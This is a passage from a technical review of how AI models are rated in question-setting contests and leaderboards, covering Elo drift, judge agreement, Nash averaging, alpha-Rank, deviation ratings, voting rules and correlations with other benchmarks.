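In MathDuels, GPT-5.4 judges disputed problems and is also the pool's best answerer. Xu and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro also judge 414 problems. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, and on the correct answer for 99.4% of the problems both kept.

The first figure is weak evidence because GPT-5.4 excluded only 11 of 570 problems in the main run. Even if all 11 were among the 414, a judge that never excluded anything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 97.3% of them. The two judges differed on about ten exclusion decisions, roughly as many as there were exclusions, so they may have applied quite different criteria for invalid problems.

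The agreement on answers is more informative. The judges chose different answers to only two problems, and when the researchers solved these by hand, they found that each judge had been wrong once. If GPT-5.4 favoured its own answers more than Gemini did, the effect was very small. Xu and colleagues expect the rankings to be essentially the same under either judge, but they don't report a recalculated table. With 30 problems per setter, excluding one that is 600 points harder than the setter's average would lower the setter's setting rating by about 20 points.

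Marro and colleagues recalculated their rankings for Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, replacing the people who settle split decisions with each of the eight contestants in turn. The ranking of models as question setters never changed. Their ranking as answerers had a Kendall's tau of 0.93 or 1 with the original, so at most one pair of models swapped places. GPT-3.5, by far the worst answerer, agreed with the human decisions 93% of the time, more often than DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale (87%).

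These rankings could not have changed much, however, because people had ruled on only 61 claims, while the ratings rest on 1,897 contests. Of those claims, 44 concerned answers and the rest concerned whether a question was sound. Reversing all 44 decisions about answers would have changed 2.3% of the results. The test shows that weak models can handle the hardest disputes about as well as people, but it doesn't show that a panel of only weak models would produce the same ranking.

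Weak judges should still do better in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking than in League of LLMs. Judges in the League mark a whole answer, which means checking every step and deciding how much each fault matters. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a critic must point to a specific error and supply what Marro and colleagues call a witness, such as a counterexample to a lemma or a step that doesn't follow. The judge then needs to read only the relevant excerpt, so a judge that can't check a 50-page proof may still easily confirm that one line divides by zero.

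A narrow claim also leaves less room for preferences about style or length. A valid witness proves that an answer is wrong, but failing to find one does not prove that the answer is right, because other critics might still find an error. The method also requires a subject in which errors can be shown with such evidence, and Marro and colleagues doubt that this is possible for creative writing or ethical reasoning.

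### How new opponents move the scale

Adding the same number to every rating doesn't change any predictions, so organisers have to fix the scale, and a common choice is to fix the average. Suppose ten models average 1000 and a new model rated 1400 joins. The eleven now average 1036, and restoring the average to 1000 takes 36 points from each of them, even though the original ten perform no worse than before. Dropping a weak model has a similar effect. If a model rated 600 leaves the original ten, the other nine lose 44 points each.

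Updating ratings after every game doesn't avoid this. If each entrant starts at 1000 and the winner gains the points the loser loses, the average stays at 1000, so the points a strong newcomer gains above 1000 come from the other entrants' ratings.

When results are additive, this drift doesn't change the gaps between models' ratings, so it matters only when comparing a model's rating with last year's. When results aren't additive, the gaps change too, and no choice of average can correct that. This may have happened to GPT-5.5 when Game Arena's pool grew.

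### Ways of holding the scale still

One remedy for drift is to fix the rating of one model, called an anchor. MathDuels fixes the answering rating of Grok 4.1 Fast at 1500, so adding new models no longer lowers the other models' ratings. But an anchor becomes less useful as the pool improves. GPT-5.4 is already 768 points ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast as an answerer. If Grok solves a question half the time, GPT-5.4 should solve it 99% of the time, so few questions give much information about both, and the size of the gap depends on the models rated between them. If the developer withdraws or alters the anchor, it can no longer link new ratings to the old scale. Using several anchors reduces that risk.

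An anchor also fixes only the level of the scale, so it doesn't stop the gaps from moving when results aren't additive.

Organisers can instead freeze a bank of questions and have every new model answer it. Answering ratings then stay comparable over time without old opponents. But a frozen bank is an ordinary benchmark, with the weaknesses that led researchers to use contests. Published questions can also end up in training data, and the bank leaves out the newest and hardest ones. Xu and colleagues found that problems from the two newest entrants beat at least one of the three previous best answerers more than three times as often as other problems did. A frozen bank also can't rate new setters, because the retired models never faced their questions.

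A third option is to keep every past result and refit all the ratings together whenever new results arrive. This uses all the data, but old models' ratings will still move if results aren't additive, and the older results come from older judges. Marro and colleagues note, for example, that an answer that survives today's critics may not survive later ones.

None of these measures corrects for a new judge. To do that, organisers need to store the answers and have the old and new judges mark a shared sample. If the new judge is harsher by the same amount for every model, one correction is enough. If the difference varies by model, as it did between the two DeepSeek judges, the old answers need marking again.

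### How well Elo copes when its assumptions fail

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight large sets of results. Seven came from games and sports, and the eighth came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They fitted ratings to half of each dataset, then checked whether adding these ratings to a fresh Bradley-Terry fit helped to explain the other half. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the added ratings should not help. The test on Chatbot Arena required different extra predictors. The Bradley-Terry model was rejected in all eight cases, with p-values of 0.001 or lower.

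As with the earlier likelihood test, a rejection doesn't show that a dataset contains cycles. The datasets are also so large that tiny departures are detectable. Tang and colleagues also found that players' skills and the choice of opponents changed over time in real games, so the ratings were estimates of something that kept changing.

Elo still predicted results well. The table compares its log loss (lower is better) with those of multidimensional Elo and a method that uses only each pair's past win rate.

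| Dataset | Contests per player | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Past win rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 52 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

The loss is the error of the best possible fixed ratings plus the extra error from learning ratings while the results come in. Tang and colleagues point out that an Elo update is a small step that reduces the latest prediction error. For suitable step sizes, a known theorem then limits the average extra error to a constant times √(N/T), for N players and T contests, even if skills change and the Bradley-Terry model is false. The theorem doesn't guarantee good predictions if even the best fixed ratings predict badly. More flexible methods can describe cycles but have much more to learn, so they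 predict better than Elo only when each player has many contests.

In Chatbot Arena, the flexible methods had plenty of data but did not improve predictions. Results there depart from the Bradley-Terry model, but this barely affects predictions. Question-setting contests are much smaller. Each model in The Token Games played 102 duels, so plain Elo may well predict better there than a method that allows for cycles, even if cycles exist.

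Good predictions don't guarantee the right order, however. Tang and colleagues prove that if all pairs are equally likely to meet, Elo eventually ranks strongly transitive players correctly, but an uneven choice of opponents can put them in the wrong order however many games they play. In this invented case, the entries are the row model's points per 100 contests:

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
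|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 60 | 92 |
| B | 45 | – | 55 | 90 |
| C | 40 | 45 | – | 60 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 40 | – |

A beats B and does better than B against both C and D. But if A meets only C, B meets only D, and C and D meet each other, the fit gives C 1070, A 1141 and B 1382, with D set at 1000. B leads A by 241 points because its rating comes only from contests against D, which it beats easily.

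### Choosing which entrants and results count

Developers and organisers can also bias ratings by choosing which models appear and how often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena contests involving 243 models. It reports that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

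Publishing the best of several scores inflates a rating even when the versions are identical, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same small model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. The two entries were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The 95% intervals were about 21 points either way, so a gap of 17 is what luck would produce. With intervals of that size, the best of ten identical entries would be rated about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

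The gain is larger when the versions differ, as real ones do. Two versions of a bigger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097. Part of such a gain is legitimate, since a developer that releases the better version has a better model. The size of the total effect is unclear from Singh and colleagues' simulations, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and another gives about 50 points from 20.

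They also found large differences in exposure. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with up to 3.3% for one from Reka, a smaller developer. The organisers had listed 47 models as retired, but 205 had almost stopped appearing. Uneven exposure doesn't bias a Bradley-Terry fit when results are additive, and showing uncertain pairings more often is efficient. Chatbot Arena's organisers had proposed that method, though Singh and colleagues argue that the actual rates didn't follow it. When results aren't additive, a model's rating depends on which opponents it faced, and a retired model keeps a rating based on contests against opponents that may have left too, as in the example with A and B.

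Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The researchers accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but propose publishing every tested version's score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

Developers also gain data when their models appear on a leaderboard, because they see the prompts that users send. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, but had little benefit on other tasks. A developer with enough of this data could raise a model's rating by fitting it to the leaderboard's users and their questions.

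## Nash averaging and other ratings that allow for cycles

Under a plain average or an Elo rating, a developer can raise a model's position by entering extra copies of an opponent it beats. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, calculates each opponent's weight from the results, so that copies share one weight between them. When results form a cycle, it rates the models in the cycle as equal, which is defensible. Its drawback is that many of the results often have no effect on the ratings.

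### How the method works

The method starts from a table with a row and a column for every model. Each entry is the row model's margin over the column model. The table is antisymmetric, so if X leads Y by 0.09, Y's entry against X is −0.09, and each model's entry against itself is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues use log odds as the entries, but the same steps apply to margins.

Now imagine two people who each choose a model without seeing the other's choice. Whoever chose the better model of the pair wins its margin from the other person, so the game is zero-sum. If one model beats all the rest, both people should choose it. In a cycle, any fixed choice loses to something, so a careful player chooses at random, with probabilities that no opponent can exploit. Those probabilities are a Nash equilibrium, and a game like this always has at least one. If pⱼ is the weight on model j and mᵢⱼ is model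 i's margin over j, the equilibrium condition is that for every model i

p₁mᵢ₁ + p₂mᵢ₂ + … + pₙmᵢₙ ≤ 0

Sometimes several sets of weights satisfy this. Nash averaging then uses the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is higher when the weights are more even. There is only one such set, because if two different equilibria tied for the greatest entropy, their average would also be an equilibrium and would have higher entropy than either.

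The left-hand side of the condition is model i's rating, which is its average margin against the equilibrium mixture. No rating can exceed zero. Every model in the mixture has a rating of exactly zero, because the mixture's average margin against itself is zero and no member can have a positive rating to offset another's negative one.

The cycle caused by the penalty for invalid questions is a small example. X beats Y by 0.09, Y beats Z by 0.34 and Z beats X by 0.08. In a cycle of three, each model's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Dividing 0.34, 0.08 and 0.09 by their sum gives weights of 0.67 for X, 0.16 for Y and 0.18 for Z. X's rating is then 0.16 × 0.09 − 0.18 × 0.08, which is zero. The same calculation gives zero for Y and for Z, so all three models tie.

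Plain averaging over opponents ranks Y first at +0.125, then X at +0.005 and Z at −0.130. Y's lead comes entirely from its big win over Z, and the equilibrium gives Z little weight.

The weights are not ratings, though they are easy to mistake for them. X has two-thirds of the weight because Y beats Z by a large margin. If Y beat Z by even more, X's weight would rise even if X's results stayed the same.

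### Copies, small errors and simple cases

Balduzzi and colleagues list three properties that a rating method should have and argue that Nash averaging has all of them. The first is invariance, meaning that adding a copy of a model changes nothing. Here is what happens when a second copy of Z joins the pool:

| Model | Plain average before | Plain average after | Nash weight before | Nash weight after | Nash rating, before and after |
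|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.005 | −0.023 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Y | +0.125 | +0.197 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Z | −0.130 | −0.087 | 0.18 | 0.09 for each copy | 0 |

X's plain average turns negative because it now counts X's loss to Z twice. The Nash ratings stay the same because every opponent has the same margin against both copies, so only their combined weight matters. Any split of Z's old weight between the copies is an equilibrium, and the entropy rule picks the even split.

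This argument can fail when the original pool has more than one equilibrium. Suppose P and Q draw with each other, P beats R by 0.10 and Q beats R by 0.30. Any mixture of P and Q is an equilibrium, and the entropy rule selects equal weights, which gives R a rating of −0.20. If we add a copy of Q, the rule puts a third of the weight on each of the three leaders, and R's rating falls to −0.23. This requires an exact tie between the leaders, which is unlikely in a long contest but common when each pair meets only a few times.

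The second property is continuity. If no entry in the measured table is wrong by more than ε, no model can actually beat the mixture calculated from that table by more than ε. This is because a rating is a weighted average of entries, so its error can't exceed the largest error in any entry.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak guarantee, because the mixture can change abruptly. If Z's 0.08 lead over X turned into a tiny deficit, X would beat both rivals and receive all the weight. Y's rating would drop from 0 to −0.09, moving it from joint first to last, even though Y's results had not changed.

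Luck alone could easily cause such a jump. In The Token Games, each model set 42 puzzles for each opponent. With that many puzzles, chance would reverse at least one of the three results nearly 30% of the time. A single reversal breaks the cycle and gives one model all the weight.

The third property is that the method should agree with intuition in simple cases. When every model's plain average is zero, as with the three specialists who each stump the next, the equilibrium weights are equal and all the models tie. When the results are additive, each margin is one rating minus another, so there is no advantage in choosing any model except the best. All the weight therefore goes to the highest-rated model, or is spread evenly over the models that tie for the highest rating.

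### When one model beats all the others

Nash averaging also gives all the weight to a single model in many pools that aren't additive. This happens whenever one model beats every other. Each model's rating is then its margin against that model, and results among the rest don't affect the ratings.

Nash averaging can produce odd rankings, as in the earlier example where A took 75 points out of 100 against B and 60 against C. A beats both, so it gets all the weight. C's rating is −0.20 and B's is −0.50, which ranks C above B even though B took 75 points out of 100 against C. The Bradley-Terry fit to these results had other problems, but it ranked B above C.

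Ignoring most of the results also makes the ratings noisier. If the leader of The Token Games beat all 17 other models, each of those models' Nash ratings would depend only on its six duels with the leader. If luck affected every duel equally, the rating's standard error would be about four times that of a plain average over all 102 of the model's duels.

One reason to give strong opponents more weight is that, in a pool with many weak models, a plain average mostly measures how reliably a model beats the weak ones. Someone choosing between the best models may not care about that. But this doesn't require giving all the weight to a single strong opponent.

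### Rating setters against answerers

The same idea works when the rows and columns are different things. Balduzzi and colleagues apply it to agents and tasks, with one player choosing an agent to get a high score and the other choosing a task to keep the score low. They illustrate the need for it with three agents and three tasks, to which someone adds a slight variant of Task 3. The last column gives the Nash ratings that follow from their scores:

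| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of Task 3 | Average of three | Average of four | Nash rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

Adding the variant reverses the order of the plain averages. It doesn't change the Nash ratings, because the equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on Task 1, 30% on Task 3, and none on the variant. In this case the method handles a near-copy as well as an exact one, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

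Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents, one of them a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place. The researchers concluded that the best programs had appeared superhuman because the selection of games happened to suit programs.

In a question-setting contest, the matrix has a row for each setter, a column for each answerer, and stump rates as entries. One player chooses a setter to maximize the stump rate, and the other chooses an answerer to minimize it. The solution is a mixture of setters and a mixture of answerers. A setter's rating is its stump rate against the mixture of answerers, and an answerer's rating is its failure rate on questions from the mixture of setters.

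Models seldom answer their own questions, so the table this version uses usually has no entries where the same model is both setter and answerer. In MathDuels, only 19 of 361 entries are missing for this reason, but a few entries can determine an equilibrium.

In an example with models X, Y and Z, Y stumps X with 30% of its valid questions and stumps Z with 90%. Z stumps X with 20% and Y with 10%, and X never stumps either of the others. The results below depend on what the organisers assume about the missing entries.

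| Assumption about a model's own questions | Weight on setters | Weight on answerers | Failure rates of X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves them | Y 10%, Z 90% | Y 90%, Z 10% | 21%, 9%, 9% |
| Fails as often as the two-strength model predicts | Y 100% | Y 100% | 30%, 16%, 90% |

Z is by far the worst answerer of the three. Yet it ties with Y for first place if the organisers assume that Z always solves its own questions, because those questions have most of the weight.

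The two-strength model predicts that Y would fail 16% of its own questions and Z 84% of its own. These predictions give a sensible order, but Y's ratings as a setter and as an answerer both depend on its failure rate on its own questions, which nobody measured. The same happens in any pool that fits the two-strength model if one model is best in both roles, because the equilibrium matches the best setter with the best answerer.

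GPT-5.4 may be such a model in The Token Games. Henniger and Poesia retested setters on their own puzzles, and those results could fill in the missing entries, though a setter may guess its own secret again. In MathDuels, different models lead in the two roles, so the organisers did measure the result that matters most.

A table of margins avoids the problem because a model's margin over itself is zero by definition, however often it would stump itself. But the table then gives only one rating per model, which doesn't separate how well the model sets questions from how well it answers them.

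### Specialists and ties

A narrow specialist can have a large effect on the mixture. In the earlier example based on the KataGo attack, model K has all the weight until the specialist that beats it joins the pool. The equilibrium on margins then puts about 31% of the weight on K, 31% on the specialist and 37% on the other 18 models combined, and all 20 models get the same rating. The Elo fit still puts K first and the specialist last.

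The Elo ratings don't show that one opponent, the specialist, almost always beats K, and the Nash ratings don't show that K does much better than the 18 others against nearly everyone. Which omission matters more depends on whether K will face opponents who are looking for its weakness. A company exposing a model to attackers should worry about the specialist, but someone choosing a practice partner for Go can ignore it.

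Adding copies of an existing opponent doesn't change Nash ratings, but adding a different opponent can change all of them at once. The ratings can therefore still drift, and in this example the new entrant changed the Nash ratings far more than the Elo ratings.

Nash averaging can also give the same rating to models with different average results. X, Y and Z are tied, but someone who expects to meet the other two equally often would do best with Y, which gains 0.125 points per pair of turns on average. Publishing the plain average beside the Nash rating would show this difference. The equilibrium weights are also useful because they show which opponents the ratings depend on.

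Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, noting that the method is adversarial and that users may have good reasons to disagree with its weights. The weights also reflect only the models and tasks included. If no setter in a pool asks about geometry, no equilibrium weighting can show that a model is bad at it.

### α-Rank

α-Rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the equilibrium with a process of repeated takeovers. Imagine a population in which everyone uses the same model. Now and then, one member tries another model at random. If the newcomer beats the current model, it usually takes over the population, and if it loses, it usually disappears. The parameter α controls how strongly results decide this. A model's rating is the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run.

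With a very large α, only the winner of each pairing matters, not the margin. In the example with X, Y and Z, the population moves from X to Z, from Z to Y and from Y back to X, and spends a third of its time on each.

Adding a copy of a model can change α-Rank's ratings. With two copies of Z, a population using X is twice as likely to meet a challenger that beats it, so it leaves X twice as fast. The long-run shares become 20% for X, 40% for Y and 20% for each copy of Z. Y is now the sole leader, although no result has changed. But α-Rank remains practical in games with many players whose payoffs don't sum to zero, where finding a Nash equilibrium can be intractable.

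### Treating prompts as players

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) addresses leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users may submit many similar prompts. It sets up a game with three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model. A judge compares the two models' answers and gives the king a score between −1 and 1. The rebel gets the negative of that score, and the prompt player gets its absolute value, so the prompt player prefers prompts that separate the models.

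The rebel receives a penalty for choosing the same model as the king, which stops both from settling on one model. A game between a setter and an answerer could treat its missing entries similarly. But the organisers choose the size of such a penalty, and their choice can affect the ratings.

Because the prompt player's interests aren't simply opposed to those of the other two, the game can have many equilibria with different ratings. To choose among them, Liu and colleagues define affinity entropy, which first compares how similar two choices' results are and treats exact copies as one choice. Taking the equilibrium with the greatest ordinary entropy doesn't work because a choice then gets more total weight when it has copies, as the example of P, Q and R showed.

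They tested this on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking at first. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, Gemini's Elo rank had fallen a long way, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500.

Liu and colleagues warn that Gemini 1.5 Pro's first place may partly reflect a preference for its own answers, because it was also the judge. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable because both used the same judgments. The ratings also had a familiar drawback, in that a small subset of the prompts largely determined them.

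A simulation gives another reason to care about copies. In each round, a developer added the highest-rated model it could build. When developers aimed for a high Elo rating, their models increasingly specialised in the skills most common among the prompts, but when they aimed for a high equilibrium rating, the models kept improving across different skills. The simulation assumes that developers can freely choose which skills to improve, so it indicates the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

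### Deviation ratings

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) extended equilibrium ratings to games with any number of players, but did not solve the problem of choosing among many equilibria. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the ratings directly, without choosing one equilibrium.

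The method uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that assigns every player a choice at random. No player can gain by ignoring the plan and committing in advance to a single choice. A model's rating is what a player would gain by committing to that model, so it is never above zero. Many joint plans qualify, so the method searches for one that minimizes the largest of these gains. It fixes the ratings this determines and repeats the search for the rest. Each step is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

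In the example of P, Q and R, this procedure puts the weight on Q because that makes committing to R as unattractive as possible. R's rating is −0.30 whether the pool has one copy of Q or two. Marris and colleagues prove that adding copies never changes a deviation rating in games with any number of players. When a two-player zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, the deviation ratings differ from the Nash ratings only by a constant.

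They applied the method to results from August 2024 on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each chose a model, and a third chose a task and was rewarded if it separated the two models. Four models tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each stood out at something different, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini.

Marris and colleagues argue that such a tie is appropriate, because ranking models that excel at different tasks requires a further assumption about which tasks matter. This argument holds for a general leaderboard, whose organisers don't know what each reader needs. Readers who do know can average the tasks with their own weights, so the results for each task are still worth publishing.

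### Voting methods

Another family of methods treats each task as a voter that ranks the models by score, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. The Copeland rule, for example, orders models by how many rivals they beat in head-to-head votes. In a question-setting contest, each question could count as a voter that ranks the answerers who solved it above those who failed. Problems that everyone solved, about 39% of the valid problems in MathDuels, would then have no effect on the result.

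Votes can form cycles even when every voter is consistent, but not when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be arranged on a line so that each voter's preference declines in both directions from its favourite. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports that this held for all subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 evaluation settings, or 41%. Many of the other settings may also be free of cycles, because preferences don't have to be single-peaked to avoid them.

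When cycles occur, a rule called maximal lotteries solves the same kind of game as Nash averaging, with the margin of votes in each cell of the payoff matrix. Copying a model doesn't affect the outcome, but copying a question does, because each question is a voter. Liu and colleagues see this as a defect for open leaderboards, where anyone can submit the same prompt repeatedly. In an election, though, it would be strange to ignore extra voters because they agree with each other, so the disagreement is about whether a question is more like a voter or a candidate.

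Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, propose a method that computes ratings from votes so that the resulting order contradicts as few votes as possible. The number of contradictions is hard to optimise directly because it jumps whenever two models swap places, so the method replaces each jump with a smooth curve and adjusts the ratings step by step. If one model beats every other head to head, the best solution always ranks it first. Elo doesn't guarantee this, as the earlier example with scores of 55, 95 and 55 showed, whereas Soft Condorcet Optimization would rank A first there.

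However, it can still change the ranking when a model is copied. If the margins between X, Y and Z are treated as majorities of votes, the order X, Y, Z contradicts only Z's narrow win over X. With a second copy of Z, that order contradicts two narrow wins worth 0.16 in total, while the order Y, Z, X contradicts only X's win over Y, worth 0.09. X therefore drops from first to last. The table compares four methods on this example.

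| Method | X, Y and Z | After adding a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Y, X, Z | Y, X, Z, but X's average turns negative |
| Nash averaging | All tied | All tied |
| α-Rank | All tied | Y leads, the rest tie |
| Fewest contradictions | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X |

### How the methods perform with noisy data

Real contests are noisy, so a rating has to cope with noise as well as copies and cycles. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, tested how quickly different methods find the right order. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method received noisy scores for two agents on one task and updated its ranking.

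The artificial data had eight agents and 50 tasks, and the agents' ranking on each task differed somewhat from a true overall order. The Atari data had eight agents and 57 games. The error below runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the true top three a method missed with how badly it ordered them. It is averaged over all rounds, so slow learning raises a method's error.

| Method | Artificial data, similar tasks | Artificial data, varied tasks | Atari |
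|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of scores | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo, batch fit | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every round, and the other two come from a batch version. Nash averaging did badly in all three columns. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to the task-choosing player, who picks the tasks on which agents score lowest. The ratings then depend on those tasks, where the agents may rank very differently from their true order. Elo was reliable throughout, despite its theoretical faults.

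The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nash averaging because it treats the order around which the tasks' rankings scatter as the right answer, whereas Nash averaging rates agents by their performance against the hardest tasks. Atari had no known true order, so the researchers used the order that disagrees least with the individual games. Soft Condorcet Optimization is designed to find nearly that order, which favours it in the last column. The results still show that Nash averaging is a poor way to get an overall order from limited data.

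### Weighting questions by what they say

All the methods so far recognise copies by their results. Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Ratings*, compare the text of the questions instead. A language model converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If vᵢ is the embedding of question i, V is the table of all the embeddings and d is the number of entries in each, the question's weight is

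wᵢ = vᵢᵀ(VᵀV + γI)⁻¹vᵢ / d

The expression in brackets measures how densely the questions fill each direction, so a question in a crowded direction gets a low weight. The constant γ keeps very rare kinds of question from getting too much weight. With γ at zero, if a question appears five times and is unrelated to all the others, each copy gets a fifth of the weight the question would get if it appeared once.

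In one example from Kaisers and colleagues, a model scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on three unrelated questions. Adding two copies of the third question cuts the model's plain average from 0.57 to 0.38, but its spectral rating stays at 0.57. They prove that even an unlimited number of exact copies can change a rating only by a bounded amount. The effect of near-copies is harder to limit, and a large enough cluster of them eventually dominates the rating. In a simulation with 100 original questions, a specialist overtook a generalist after about 100 near-copies under the plain average and about 10,000 under the spectral rating.

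They then looked for copies in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Among its 14,042 questions, 106 appear twice, and 740 in all have an exact or close match. Although copies can in principle distort a ranking badly, the correction reversed only 21 of the 2,850 pairs in a ranking of 76 models, and the leading models kept the same order.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) gives formal rules for such weights. Similar tasks should share weight, and adding a near-copy of one task shouldn't change the weights of tasks beyond a chosen distance from it.

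Comparing puzzles by their text can identify different copies than comparing them by their results. Half of GPT-5.5's puzzles in The Token Games involved cryptography, so weighting by text would probably discount many of them even if they stumped different opponents. A puzzle about calendars and one about hashing might have unrelated texts but produce the same results because both depend on careful arithmetic. An advantage of weighting by text is that the organisers of a new contest can fix the weights before any model has answered a question. The weights then can't depend on which models enter as answerers, although they still depend on the embedding model and on what the setters chose to write.

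## Whether the rating reflects one capability

A rating can be free of cycles, additive and stable but still combine several unrelated abilities. Suppose a model wins duels partly through reasoning skill, r, and partly through care in avoiding invalid questions, c, so that

log odds that i beats j = (rᵢ + cᵢ) − (rⱼ + cⱼ)

These results fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, because r + c is a single number for each model. But r and c may be unrelated, and a task that needs only reasoning could rank the models differently. Similarly, decathlon points always produce a consistent order, but the athlete with the most points may not be the fastest sprinter.

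Evidence that a rating reflects a single ability has to come from tasks outside the contest. If a rating measures mathematical reasoning, it should agree closely with other measures of mathematical reasoning and less closely with measures of different abilities. It should also predict how models will do on new tasks, preferably better than existing tests do.

### Correlations with other tests

Researchers have published rank correlations between three of the question-setting contests and outside tests, and most are high. The tests include ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), TextQuests (text adventure games), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and three mathematics competitions.

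| Contest and measure | Outside test | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games, overall rating | Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.69 | 0.26 to 0.91 |
| | ARC-AGI | 13 | 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| | SWE-Bench Pro | 14 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.90 |
| | TextQuests | 14 | 0.77 | 0.31 to 0.96 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 17 | 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.93 |
| The Token Games, share of setting turns won | ARC-AGI | 13 | 0.90 | about 0.7 to 1.0 |
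| | SWE-Bench Pro | 14 | 0.57 | about 0.0 to 0.9 |
| The Token Games, share of valid puzzles solved | ARC-AGI | 13 | 0.80 | about 0.4 to 0.9 |
| | SWE-Bench Pro | 14 | 0.80 | about 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, answering rating | AIME 2025 | 8 | 0.85 | about 0.3 to 1.0 |
| | BRUMO 2025 | 8 | 0.83 | about 0.3 to 1.0 |
| | HMMT February 2025 | 8 | 0.82 | about 0.3 to 1.0 |
| SepaRank, total score | Average of many tests | 11 | 0.94 | about 0.8 to 1.0 |

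Henniger and Poesia calculated the first five intervals by resampling the models. The others are rough estimates from a standard approximation. Marro and colleagues publish narrower intervals, such as 0.74 to 0.95 for AIME, but they resampled the question topics and kept the same eight models. Their intervals therefore leave out the main uncertainty, which is whether other models would show the same agreement.

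These correlations make it unlikely that The Token Games' ratings are arbitrary, but AI tests typically agree with one another about this well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

Agreement with five tests is also weaker evidence than five separate confirmations would be. Among the 13 models with scores on all five, the rankings on Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI have a correlation of 0.96, so agreeing with one nearly guarantees agreeing with the other. These two tests agree more closely with each other than either does with the duel rating. Luck in the duels explains little of that difference, since Henniger and Poesia estimate that it lowers the duel rating's correlations with the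 tests by at most 0.01. They conclude that the duels measure something partly different from the tests. One difference is that the duels reward setting questions cautiously, as described earlier.

Predicting new results is a stricter test, but the published evidence comes only from within the contests. The two-strength model fitted by Marro and colleagues predicted results on held-out questions well, but those questions had the same setters and answerers as the questions used to fit it.

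### How a wide range of models raises a correlation

In this invented example, a contest and a test both place the four strong models above the four weak ones but disagree about the order within each group:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the contest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank on the test | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The correlation between contest ratings and test results is 0.76 across all eight models, but exactly zero within both the top four and the bottom four. A reader choosing between A, B, C and D therefore couldn't use their contest ratings to predict which would do better on the test.

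Critique-Resilient Benchmarking has this structure, with four strong models and four much weaker ones. If a mathematics competition separated the two groups but ranked the models within each group at random, the correlation would still average 0.76. The published values of 0.82 to 0.85 are only slightly higher.

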